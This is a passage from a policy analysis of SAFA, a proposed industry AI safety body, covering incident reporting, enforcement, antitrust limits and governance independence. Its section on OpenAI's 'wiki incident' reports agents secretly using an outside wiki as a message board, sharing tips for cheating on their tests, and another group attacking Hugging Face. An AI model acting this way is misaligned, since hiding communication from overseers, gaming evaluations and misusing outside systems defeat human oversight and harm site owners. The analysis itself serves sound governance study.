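SAFA's remaining task is to write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. The Forum's voluntary agreement already covers sharing similar information between companies. Common reporting forms would only be a firmer version of that agreement, while a duty to report incidents to someone outside the industry would be new. The September reports don't make clear which of these the working group wants, or who would receive the incident reports.

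OpenAI's "wiki incident" is a good test case for what such a rule would need. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence that OpenAI's AI agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for software developers. They counted roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI admitted the next day that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (2026) reports that the agents spent about two months on the German site and shared tips for cheating on tests that OpenAI was giving them.

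It is less certain how long OpenAI knew. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and did not say when it had learned of the episode. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that the company knew before July, when another group of its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Part of the evidence is that visits to the wiki came from OpenAI's network addresses just before the posting stopped. The visits suggest that someone at OpenAI knew, but they don't show who or how much they understood. If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI stayed silent for at least five weeks and possibly months.

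OpenAI defended itself by saying that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, it called for standards on "when and how we share misalignment incidents", meaning cases where an AI system fails to follow human intentions. The industry does lack such a standard, but this only partly excuses OpenAI, which had disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July without one. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, then asked whether the company knew of similar cases, and according to Ryan it refused to answer.

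It's hard to find an existing rule that would clearly have brought the case into the open sooner:

- **The Forum's agreement.** OpenAI could have told the other members under it, but did not have to, and the public would still have heard nothing.
- **US law.** Nolan reports that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose the incident.
- **EU law.** Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two. But the related code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the wiki case fits neither category cleanly.

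The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report, but would not say when the report arrived. OpenAI might therefore have met the EU deadline without the public knowing. A rule that requires a company to report promptly to a regulator may not require anyone to tell the people affected.

On 16 September OpenAI published its own voluntary rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The framework sets out which examples of misalignment the company will report, how it will disclose them and what each report will include. OpenAI released it with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

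This was quick, and the six reports went beyond what OpenAI was required to disclose. However, a company that writes its own voluntary rules also decides how to apply them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on critical safety incidents that covers external reporting, but it helps only when the company decides that an event is critical. Mowshowitz argues that disclosure has to be mandatory rather than left to the labs. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that expanding the current transparency laws would be a more durable solution than voluntary disclosure.

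To catch the wiki case, a rule would have to cover events that cause no obvious harm. A ban on "unauthorised access" might not be enough either, because a wiki is a site that people edit communally, and a lab could argue that its agents had broken into nothing. Something like this might work:

> *This is an illustration, not a real or proposed rule.* If a developer's AI agents make substantial use of an outside website or computer system in a way the developer did not intend, the developer must notify the system's owner and SAFA, and publish a short notice, within 15 days of any employee learning of it.

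If an OpenAI employee had noticed the posts on, say, 1 August, the company would have had to publish by 16 August, nearly three weeks before the researchers did.

The rule would need to define "substantial" with a number. Otherwise labs would either report every trivial error, such as a form that an agent submitted twice, or report nothing. If the reporting deadline ran from when an employee learned of an incident, labs would have a reason not to look very hard, so the rule would probably also need to require them to monitor what their agents do on outside systems. If the full details would help attackers, the lab could publish a brief notice first and explain later.

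Finding out whether a lab had complied would still be a problem. In this case the researchers could rebuild deleted pages from the wiki's public edit history. If the same thing had happened entirely on OpenAI's own computers, outsiders would have had no evidence to work from. Even investigators invited by a lab may see only some of the evidence. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI left the wiki out of what METR and Redwood, another AI safety research group, could have investigated. An auditor checking compliance with SAFA's incident rules would therefore need to read a lab's internal incident records and choose for itself which incidents to follow up.

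## What would make a lab comply

A body can write rules without having the power to enforce them. For example, a council founded by Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies writes the security standard for shops that handle card numbers, but the card companies and banks enforce it through their contracts. A shop that ignores the standard can face charges or lose the right to take cards.

Almost all of SAFA's reported tasks involve writing standards. Nobody has set out its enforcement powers, and the reported plan has no government backing. If a lab ignored a SAFA standard, someone else might have to enforce it, as the card companies do for the council's standards.

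### Where FINRA's force comes from

FINRA is a private organisation, but its power comes from a federal statute, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and from later amendments to it. The law gives FINRA five things that a club of companies could not give itself:

- **Compulsory membership.** With narrow exceptions, a firm that deals in securities with the American public must belong to FINRA.
- **Approved rules.** FINRA submits its rules to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which usually invites public comment before it approves or rejects them. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules itself.
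- **Access to evidence.** FINRA can demand documents and testimony from member firms and their staff, and can bar people who refuse from the industry.
- **Penalties.** It can fine, suspend or expel. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, of which $57 million was a fine and the rest went to customers.
- **Appeals.** A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

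The threat of expulsion is much of the reason firms comply with the other powers, because an expelled firm generally can't stay in business. Courts watch expulsions closely for the same reason. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the case. The judges thought a private body probably could not impose such a penalty before the government had reviewed it.

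Copying FINRA's committees and rulebook would not give SAFA any of these powers. Even its access to evidence would depend on the labs' goodwill. Three policy experts point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations) that labs now grant access to their models at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements, one release at a time. A lab that disliked its last result could refuse the tester access to its next model.

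### A model that fails its test

Suppose several labs have agreed on the practice-network test from the earlier example. If a model succeeds in two or more of ten attempts, an assessor must confirm its safeguards before release. One lab's new model succeeds four times, and the assessor gets past its safeguards in a day. A rival has just launched a strong model, and the lab wants to release its own on Monday.

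Under the Forum, the lab can go ahead. Members have no published duty to follow the Forum's advice, and the Forum has no common pass mark. Other members might hear about the failure through the information-sharing agreement, if the lab chose to tell them. The main restraint would be the lab's own safety framework, in which it might have promised to hold back such a model.

The lab could probably go ahead under SAFA too, because the reports describe its standards as voluntary. SAFA might be able to publish the result or refuse to list the model as compliant, but no report mentions either power. If it could do neither, the public might never hear about the failure.

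The compulsory stage of Hassabis's design would block the release in the United States, but he did not name a penalty or an agency to enforce it. The wording would also let the lab keep using the model internally, where someone might steal it or it might misbehave, or release it abroad. If the lab published the trained parameters abroad, Americans could download them.

A statute like FINRA's would make the release a breach of the rules. The body could demand the test records, hold a hearing, fine the lab and eventually expel it, which would bar it from legally selling frontier models. The lab could appeal to a federal agency and then to a court. But FINRA mostly punishes misconduct after it happens, and contested cases can take years. That would be too slow for a model that attackers could use the day it is released. An AI statute would therefore need to let the body hold back a model before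 sale and provide an appeal that takes days. In this respect, Hassabis's compulsory stage is more like drug approval than FINRA.

### Sources of force without a statute

**Contracts** are the strongest tool the companies could create by themselves. Each founder could sign an agreement to submit its models, hold back any that failed and pay if it broke the rules. For example, each might deposit $500 million, which SAFA would keep if the depositor released a failed model. That would be a deterrent, but the founders could amend the contract or leave, and it would not bind other companies. US courts also often refuse to enforce an agreed payment that looks like a punishment rather than an estimate of the loss.

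**Publicity** is easier to use, and it has already worked once. OpenAI published its rules for reporting misalignment 12 days after outsiders exposed the wiki incident. But the outsiders had to find the incident first. Publicity would be much more useful to SAFA if SAFA could publish a failed result without the lab's consent.

Public claims also carry some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive acts, and the investigation could lead to civil penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which relays CBS and ABC reports. In *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, Curi (2026) reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. If a lab advertised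 that its model met a SAFA standard when the model had failed, the FTC would have a fairly simple deception case. A lab could avoid this risk by making no claim.

**Customers** could refuse to buy models that hadn't passed. Cloud providers that resell other firms' models are best placed to act like the card networks, because a lab they turned away would lose an important sales channel. But the largest of them, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have all invested in leading labs, and Google is also a SAFA founder. Ordinary business customers also have limited reason to care about this kind of failure. A model with excellent hacking skills is a useful security tool for a bank that licenses it, but a hospital that a criminal attacks with the same model has no say in the sale. The federal government is a more promising customer, since it buys a lot of software and has reason to care about national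 security.

**Insurers** could charge more for cover, or refuse it, if a lab ignored the standards. This is probably the weakest source of pressure to comply for now. Insurers have very little data on rare AI disasters, and US law does not generally require a lab to insure against causing one, so a lab facing a high premium could go without cover.

**Laws that adopt private standards** would be much stronger than any of these. Many American states and cities have made the National Electrical Code compulsory. A private association writes the code, and local inspectors enforce it. But legislators usually adopt a particular edition of a standard, partly because it can be unconstitutional to let a private body rewrite the law later. For AI, a fixed edition would soon be out of date, since Hassabis wanted evaluations to change as often as every quarter. A law could avoid this problem by having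 a public agency approve each update, much as the SEC approves FINRA's rules.

### The laws that already bind the labs

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI. These laws rely heavily on what developers write about their own safety procedures, which may give SAFA a way to get labs to comply with its standards.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
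|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | Due on 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main duties for the largest developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Assess and reduce systemic risks; the code sets out one way to do it |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
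| Power to stop a release | No express power | No express power | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Possible use of a SAFA standard | A lab writes it into its framework | A lab writes it into its framework | Evidence of good practice, or a model for official standards |

SB 53 is the most useful law for making a lab comply. It requires a large developer to describe how its framework incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", and then to comply with that framework. If a lab wrote "we will not release a model that fails the SAFA network test" into its framework and then released a model that had failed, California's attorney general could sue. SAFA's voluntary standard would then have some legal force, even though California had never adopted it.

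Two things limit the pressure on a lab to comply. It can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the fine is small. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.002% of that revenue, although several violations would cost more. It's also debatable whether a standard written by three companies counts as an industry consensus.

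The EU has far stronger powers and could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion. The code of practice commits its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. A lab that released the failed model in Europe would therefore be in an awkward position, even if no SAFA rule forbade the release. Regulators could treat a SAFA test as evidence, but they would not have to accept a pass. SAFA's requirements would have to go through Europe's official standards organisations to become a "harmonised standard", which creates a legal presumption that a company complies.

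Congress could change the legal reasons for American labs to comply. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would stop states from making or enforcing laws on AI model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the bill would require audits of the leading labs twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Such a law could remove the reason SB 53 provides and create another, since somebody would have to decide who was fit to carry out the audits.

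The White House accord of September 2026 is much weaker than any of these laws. It is not legally enforceable, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that, according to the accord, it may make sense to turn the promised audits and board oversight into law "over time".

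### Responsible Care and the nuclear operators

Other industries have tried to police themselves after frightening accidents. Two American attempts stand out because they had very different results and researchers have studied them in detail.

The chemical industry's main US trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to commit to codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. For its first decade or so, the programme did not require outside certification, and the association did not expel members for failing to meet the codes.

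King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the programme's members with non-members using US data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering about 3,600 facilities owned by some 1,500 firms. They compared each firm's emissions with the amount expected from facilities of the same size and line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Firms with relatively high emissions were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from the programme's good reputation.

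This doesn't prove that joining made a firm dirtier, since the firms that joined were different to begin with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for that in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* and found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. But their companion study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by roughly two-thirds.

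One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If that is right, voluntary AI standards should work better against dangers to the lab itself, such as the theft of its model, than against dangers to others, such as a model that helps someone attack a hospital.

The nuclear industry went much further. US operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial US reactor belongs to it. Inspection teams, which include experts from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with the others. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

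Safety improved a great deal. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a reactor, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. It's hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every operator joined, so there is no comparison group, and the government tightened its own rules in the same years.

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the best-known account of how INPO worked, describes how INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company that ran the plant a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left. Private pressure mattered only after a regulator had shown that it would shut a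 plant down.

INPO had inspections, grades, an insurer and a regulator that could close plants, while the early Responsible Care had almost none of these. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade association programmes and found evidence that sanctions matter, since the one with a credible threat of expulsion avoided attracting the dirtier firms. The nuclear companies also had a strong shared interest in safety, because another meltdown anywhere could have ended nuclear power across the country. Most of them had local monopolies, so they could admit mistakes to each other without losing customers.

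Like the nuclear operators, the frontier labs are few, and one disaster could bring strict laws on all of them. But the labs compete directly for customers, staff and investors. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists domestic and global competition and the pursuit of profit among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. As reported, SAFA would have qualified auditors, which early Responsible Care lacked, but no American regulator that could do what the nuclear commission did at Peach Bottom. The European Commission comes closest, but its power covers only the European market.

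### Antitrust limits

The more force the labs agree among themselves to give SAFA, the more legal risk they take. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as price fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which considers an agreement's actual effects on competition.

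An agreement on a common test is fairly safe under antitrust law, especially if the labs publish the test and each decides alone what to do about the result. An agreement to delay releases is much riskier, because rivals would be jointly limiting what customers can buy. A 14-day testing period would be easier to defend than an open-ended pause, since it is short and necessary for the test.

Excluding developers is risky when the rule that excludes them suits the companies that wrote it. If SAFA certified only developers that could withdraw a model after release, no developer of open-weight models could qualify, because nobody can recall copies that others have already downloaded. There is a decent safety argument for that rule, but a court would ask whether a less restrictive one could have dealt with the same danger.

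Good intentions are not a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Court held a standards body liable after volunteers with ties to one manufacturer used its safety code to cast doubt on a competitor's product. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), it upheld liability for a maker of steel electrical conduit that had helped pack a standards meeting with friendly voters to keep plastic conduit out of the standard.

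A 2004 law gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust suits. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a qualifying body's standards work, and a body that notifies the government can also limit its liability to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. To qualify, a body needs open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. A SAFA that three companies ran in private probably wouldn't qualify. The law also doesn't protect the companies that take part in a standards body, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would remain exposed.

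Federal oversight would also have helped here. Courts have held that antitrust law does not apply to some conduct that the SEC actively supervises. A SAFA with no government supervisor could not make that argument.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. The plaintiffs object to a collective decision that makes subscriptions less valuable, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking for an exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their evidence looks thin, since the complaint relies on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). A signed SAFA contract that delayed releases would give future plaintiffs much stronger evidence.

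The founders differ over how much protection they need. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin the work. Both may be right, because Altman was talking about starting safety work, while Amodei was talking about coordinating the pace of development.

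Washington has shown some interest in a narrow antitrust exemption and a lot of hostility to a broad one. A bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would protect labs that share information about threats (Mills 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*), which would help the Forum's information sharing more than it would help SAFA. At one stage, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration called a broader request, which would have allowed a coordinated slowdown, "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's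 *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Guidance looks more achievable than a formal exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed one but thought advice from the authorities would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". A letter would be worth having, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing.

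The safest design for SAFA is therefore also weak, because each lab would decide for itself whether to release a model. SAFA would publish its tests and let independent auditors run them. Only a public authority could then ban a model that failed without asking rival labs to police each other's launches.

### The objection to self-regulation

Bill Gates said in September 2026 that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised leaving regulation to the labs. Stan reports both remarks as criticism of industry self-policing in general. They apply especially to SAFA because the companies writing the standards would also lose money when a model fails. The standard matters most when a rival has just launched something better, because that is when a lab is most tempted to ignore a bad result.

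The best defence of a voluntary SAFA is that the labs had no willing regulator to turn to. 李 reports that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. A voluntary SAFA looks poor next to a strong public regulator, but it could be a real improvement on each lab marking its own tests in private, particularly if it published failures. It could also start sooner than a new agency and give legislators a tested standard to adopt, instead of having to invent one after a disaster.

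This reply is a convincing case for starting with SAFA, but a much weaker one for relying on it alone. The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a model for offshore drilling, and in 2011 it recommended that the oil industry set up its own safety institute to supplement government enforcement, not replace it. Likewise, founders who see SAFA as a first step should be willing to support a law that would let someone else stop their releases. Gates and Clegg will have been right about SAFA if the founders use it to argue that no such law is needed.

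## How independent each body is

A voluntary SAFA could not do much to a lab that ignored it, so its influence would depend largely on whether legislators, customers and the public believed its findings. They would have good reason to doubt a body that the labs controlled, and a lab can have control without a majority on the board. Five questions help to find it:

- Who appoints the board, and who can remove its members?
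- Who pays, and how quickly could they stop?
- Who employs the experts, and where will those experts want to work next?
- Who decides which models the experts may examine, and for how long?
- Who may publish the results, and can a lab block them?

A body can be independent in one respect but not in others. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that governed OpenAI had full legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so. But it didn't have the backing of the staff or of Microsoft, which was OpenAI's main investor and its supplier of computing power. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days.

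### Independence from government

SAFA would reportedly have no government oversight, but the three companies that plan to found it could still control it.

Freedom from government has some value. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, writes that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic switch off its newly released model Fable 5. Informal negotiations later ended the restriction. Officials might pressure a testing body inside that department to reach the results they wanted. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas thinks a private board that the president can't dismiss would better protect against partisan swings.

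But Thomas also wants a government supervisor that would approve the private body's rules and could veto candidates for its board. SAFA as reported has no such supervisor, so if the founders picked a weak board, no public official could veto their choices.

SAFA would be more independent of government than FINRA or the body Hassabis designed, but no more independent than the Forum, which has no public officials on its board.

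### Who controls the Forum

Member companies control the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum says their representatives make up its operating board. Its tax filing for 2024, reproduced on the data site Siviq, records a single class of voting members, so there is no separate class for outsiders.

The Forum's members also fund it. In 2024 it took in about $2.0 million and spent about $1.0 million, so it ended the year with nearly a year's costs in reserve. That reserve and the three-year commitment from new members would help the Forum survive a dispute with one member, but not a loss of interest among all of them.

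The Forum has 501(c)(6) status, the US tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. These bodies promote the common interests of an industry, while a charity has to serve the public. The status alone doesn't show how independent a body is, because FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, has it too.

The Forum's policy against lobbying is a real restraint, because a 501(c)(6) organisation may legally lobby. But the restraint is narrow, since federal disclosure law does not count testimony to a congressional committee, such as Meserole's in June, as lobbying, and the Forum's members can still lobby for themselves.

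The Forum relies heavily on its member firms for expertise. This is hard to avoid, because many of the people who know most about a lab's safety tests work for that lab, but it means the companies help write the advice about their own conduct. The Forum has no published right to examine a member's model, and it hasn't said whether a member can block a report.

These would be poor arrangements for an inspector. They are normal for a trade association, and the Forum openly calls itself "industry-supported".

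The founders of the Frontier Model Forum once planned to bring in outsiders. In 2023 the Forum promised to establish its advisory board "over the coming months". In September 2024 it still said it would create a "global advisory board" of leaders from across the AI field. By September 2026 it had removed that line from its website. There is no known announcement of a member or a meeting, so the founders probably never formed the board, although the Forum has not confirmed this.

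An advisory board would not have changed who controlled the Forum, but the promise to create one still matters for SAFA because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all took part in it. If they say SAFA will add independent directors later, it would be reasonable to ask that its charter include those seats from the first day.

### What is known about SAFA

Almost nothing about SAFA's independence has reached the public:

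| Question | The Forum | SAFA |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the board? | The member companies | Unknown. The founders' working group is discussing people for the top posts (reported) |
| Who pays? | The member companies | Unknown. Probably the three founders (inferred) |
| Who employs the experts? | The Forum has a staff, and members lend expertise | Unknown. The group has discussed scientific advisers (reported) |
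| Who grants access to models? | Each lab decides for itself | Unknown. Each lab would decide unless it signed a contract (inferred) |
| Who may publish results? | No published rule on whether members can block a report | Unknown |

The founders could still fill these gaps well. For example, they could put five years of funding into a trust rather than pay an annual fee that each of them could cancel after a bad test result. Both would be industry funding, but only the trust would let SAFA's staff displease a founder without worrying about next year's salaries.

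### The people under consideration

李 of Wallstreetcn, relaying The Information, names six people whom the working group has discussed. The first four came up for posts such as chief executive or chair, and the last two as scientific advisers:

- Sriram Krishnan was a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He then advised the White House on AI policy from January 2025 to June 2026, according to 李 of Cailian Press. His old firm has invested in OpenAI and in a competitor, xAI.
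- Arati Prabhakar ran the White House science office under President Biden. Decades earlier she ran NIST, the agency that now houses CAISI, and she has also worked in venture capital.
- Condoleezza Rice, secretary of state under George W. Bush, has sat on the board of C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses.
- David Friedberg is an entrepreneur and venture investor. He worked at Google in its early years, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, has backed his investment firm.
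- Beth Barnes founded and runs METR, which tests frontier models with the labs' cooperation. She used to work at OpenAI.
- Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and advises CAISI. He once ran the OpenAI team that worked on aligning language models, as Computer Weekly noted. MeriTalk later reported his appointment as head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor.

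Some of the six had heard nothing from the working group, although 李 of Cailian Press reports, without naming a source, that the companies had approached Krishnan.

Past jobs at a lab are the least worrying of these ties. Most people who understand frontier models well learned about them at a lab or by working closely with one, so a ban on former employees would leave SAFA with very few experts. Current ties are more serious. If Christiano kept the seat at the OpenAI Foundation, he would help oversee OpenAI while advising on the standards it had to meet. METR is an obvious candidate to become a certified auditor, so Barnes, its head, would be advising on qualifications that METR would need. Either could deal with the conflict by giving up one role or staying out of certain decisions.

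Krishnan left the White House three months before the names leaked, and Christiano advises the government's testing unit. These ties could help SAFA by giving it an informal channel to the government, though informal influence is harder for the public to see than a supervisor's published powers.

### What a respected leader could secure

A chief executive with Rice's reputation could reach the head of any lab by phone and recruit people who would never join an unknown organisation. Her resignation would also make news. But her reputation would not give SAFA access to a model that a lab preferred to withhold.

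Suppose SAFA's testers find that a new model gives beginners too much help with dangerous virus research, and the lab that made it calls the test flawed and refuses to supply its next model. If that lab also pays a third of SAFA's budget and has lent it half the testers, the chief executive can complain in public or resign. Resigning works only once, and the founders would choose the successor.

Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) discussed this weakness on *Lawfare Daily*, a law and security podcast, a month before the SAFA plan leaked. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argued that the make-up of the board can be decided later. He said that without the right funding, enough talent and binding access to models, the board would be just another committee.

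Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, shows that a good reputation and fairly secure funding don't guarantee a body access to the facts. Its famous members have included a former prime minister of Denmark, and in 2019 Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund it. But in 2021 the board complained that Meta had not been fully open with it about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment.

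Candidates for a job at SAFA will have the most bargaining power before they accept. They could ask for several years of funding in advance, a written right to examine models, and permission to publish a result over a lab's objection. If the founders refused, that would help a candidate judge how independent the job would be.

### Credit ratings and FINRA's board

Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy had already set out, in their July 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, how to build such protections into a body from the start. Tabassi used to be chief AI adviser at NIST, and Duffy works on digital policy at the Council. They were responding to Hassabis's design and a similar proposal under White House review rather than SAFA, but most of their argument applies to it too.

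Some people compare labs that pay for their own evaluators with companies that pay for their own credit ratings. A bank selling a bond pays an agency to rate how safe the bond is, and may switch to another agency if the first is too strict. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to huge numbers of securities backed by risky mortgages. A US government commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

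The comparison with rating agencies fits SAFA's auditors better than SAFA itself. There would be only one SAFA, so a lab couldn't threaten to take its business to another. But if each lab chose and paid its own auditor from SAFA's approved list, the auditors would have much the same reason to be lenient as the rating agencies.

SAFA could make auditors more independent of the companies they audit by assigning them itself, paying them from a shared fund and rechecking some of their work. This approach worked in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and three other economists randomly assigned auditors to about half the factories, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely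 to report illegal pollution as legal, and the factories then polluted less. Because the economists made several changes at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from changing how auditors were paid.

FINRA tries to limit industry influence through the makeup of its board. Its by-law *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires more public governors than industry governors. FINRA currently reserves 11 of the 22 seats for public governors, 10 for industry governors, and one for its chief executive. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a brokerage firm.

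FINRA's board is less independent of the industry than it sounds. Its public governors outnumber the industry governors by one and hold exactly half the seats. The chair comes from a brokerage firm, Raymond James Financial. The public governors include a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a retired technology chief from Morgan Stanley. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, while the board appoints the public ones. A senior executive of Robinhood, the trading app that FINRA penalised in 2021, now holds an industry seat.

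Lawyers who represent investors against their brokers have complained about this for years. *FINRA Governance Review*, from their association, PIABA, concluded that public governors often give the industry additional representation. According to Waddell (2017), in *FINRA Board Rife With Conflicts*, the review found apparent conflicts among six of 13 then-current and recent public governors, including the co-chief executive of the world's largest hedge fund. These lawyers make their living from disputes with brokers, and the board has changed since 2017, but the current list of governors suggests that the basic problem remains.

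The Council on Foreign Relations paper calls this "composition drift", meaning that shifting conflicts among the public members can pull a board away from public priorities. In the conversation with Klonick and colleagues, Duffy gave the example of a governor from a state that depends on one industry. FINRA's governors don't represent states, so the former bank executives are a better example. A person can have no current business with an industry and still see the world much as people in it do.

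### Splitting the work into three

Instead of relying on the board, the Council on Foreign Relations authors would split the work between separate organisations with separate money. The practice-network test from the earlier sections shows how this could work:

- **Safety specifications** define what counts as safe. Someone has to decide that two successful break-ins out of ten are too many. The authors would fund this work only with neutral money, without a single dollar that an AI company had generated.
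- **Infrastructure** is the practice network itself and the software that records what the model does. The labs could pay for it through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which develops shared AI benchmarks, and every evaluator could use it.
- **Evaluation** means running the test and judging the result. The authors suggest institutions with a record of public service, for example the research organisation RAND working with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group.

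Duffy said in the podcast that the evaluators should not write the specifications either. That seems right, since an evaluator would be tempted to require whatever it was already good at measuring.

The proposal would also tie funding to access. Each lab would sign a multi-year agreement covering both, including access to models it used only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw either one. The agreement would be accompanied by publication rules set in advance because, according to the proposal, officials tend to classify more and more without clear boundaries. The public would see a rating, the lab would get confidential findings, and only people with security clearance would see the details of dangerous capabilities. The body could not publish everything, because its early access to every frontier model would make it a prime target for foreign spies.

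As reported, SAFA looks almost like the reverse of this proposal. The three labs would probably fund it, and most of its tasks consist of writing specifications, the one job the proposal would bar industry from funding. The founders could comply by funding the test equipment and leaving the standards to someone else, but SAFA would then lose most of its planned work.

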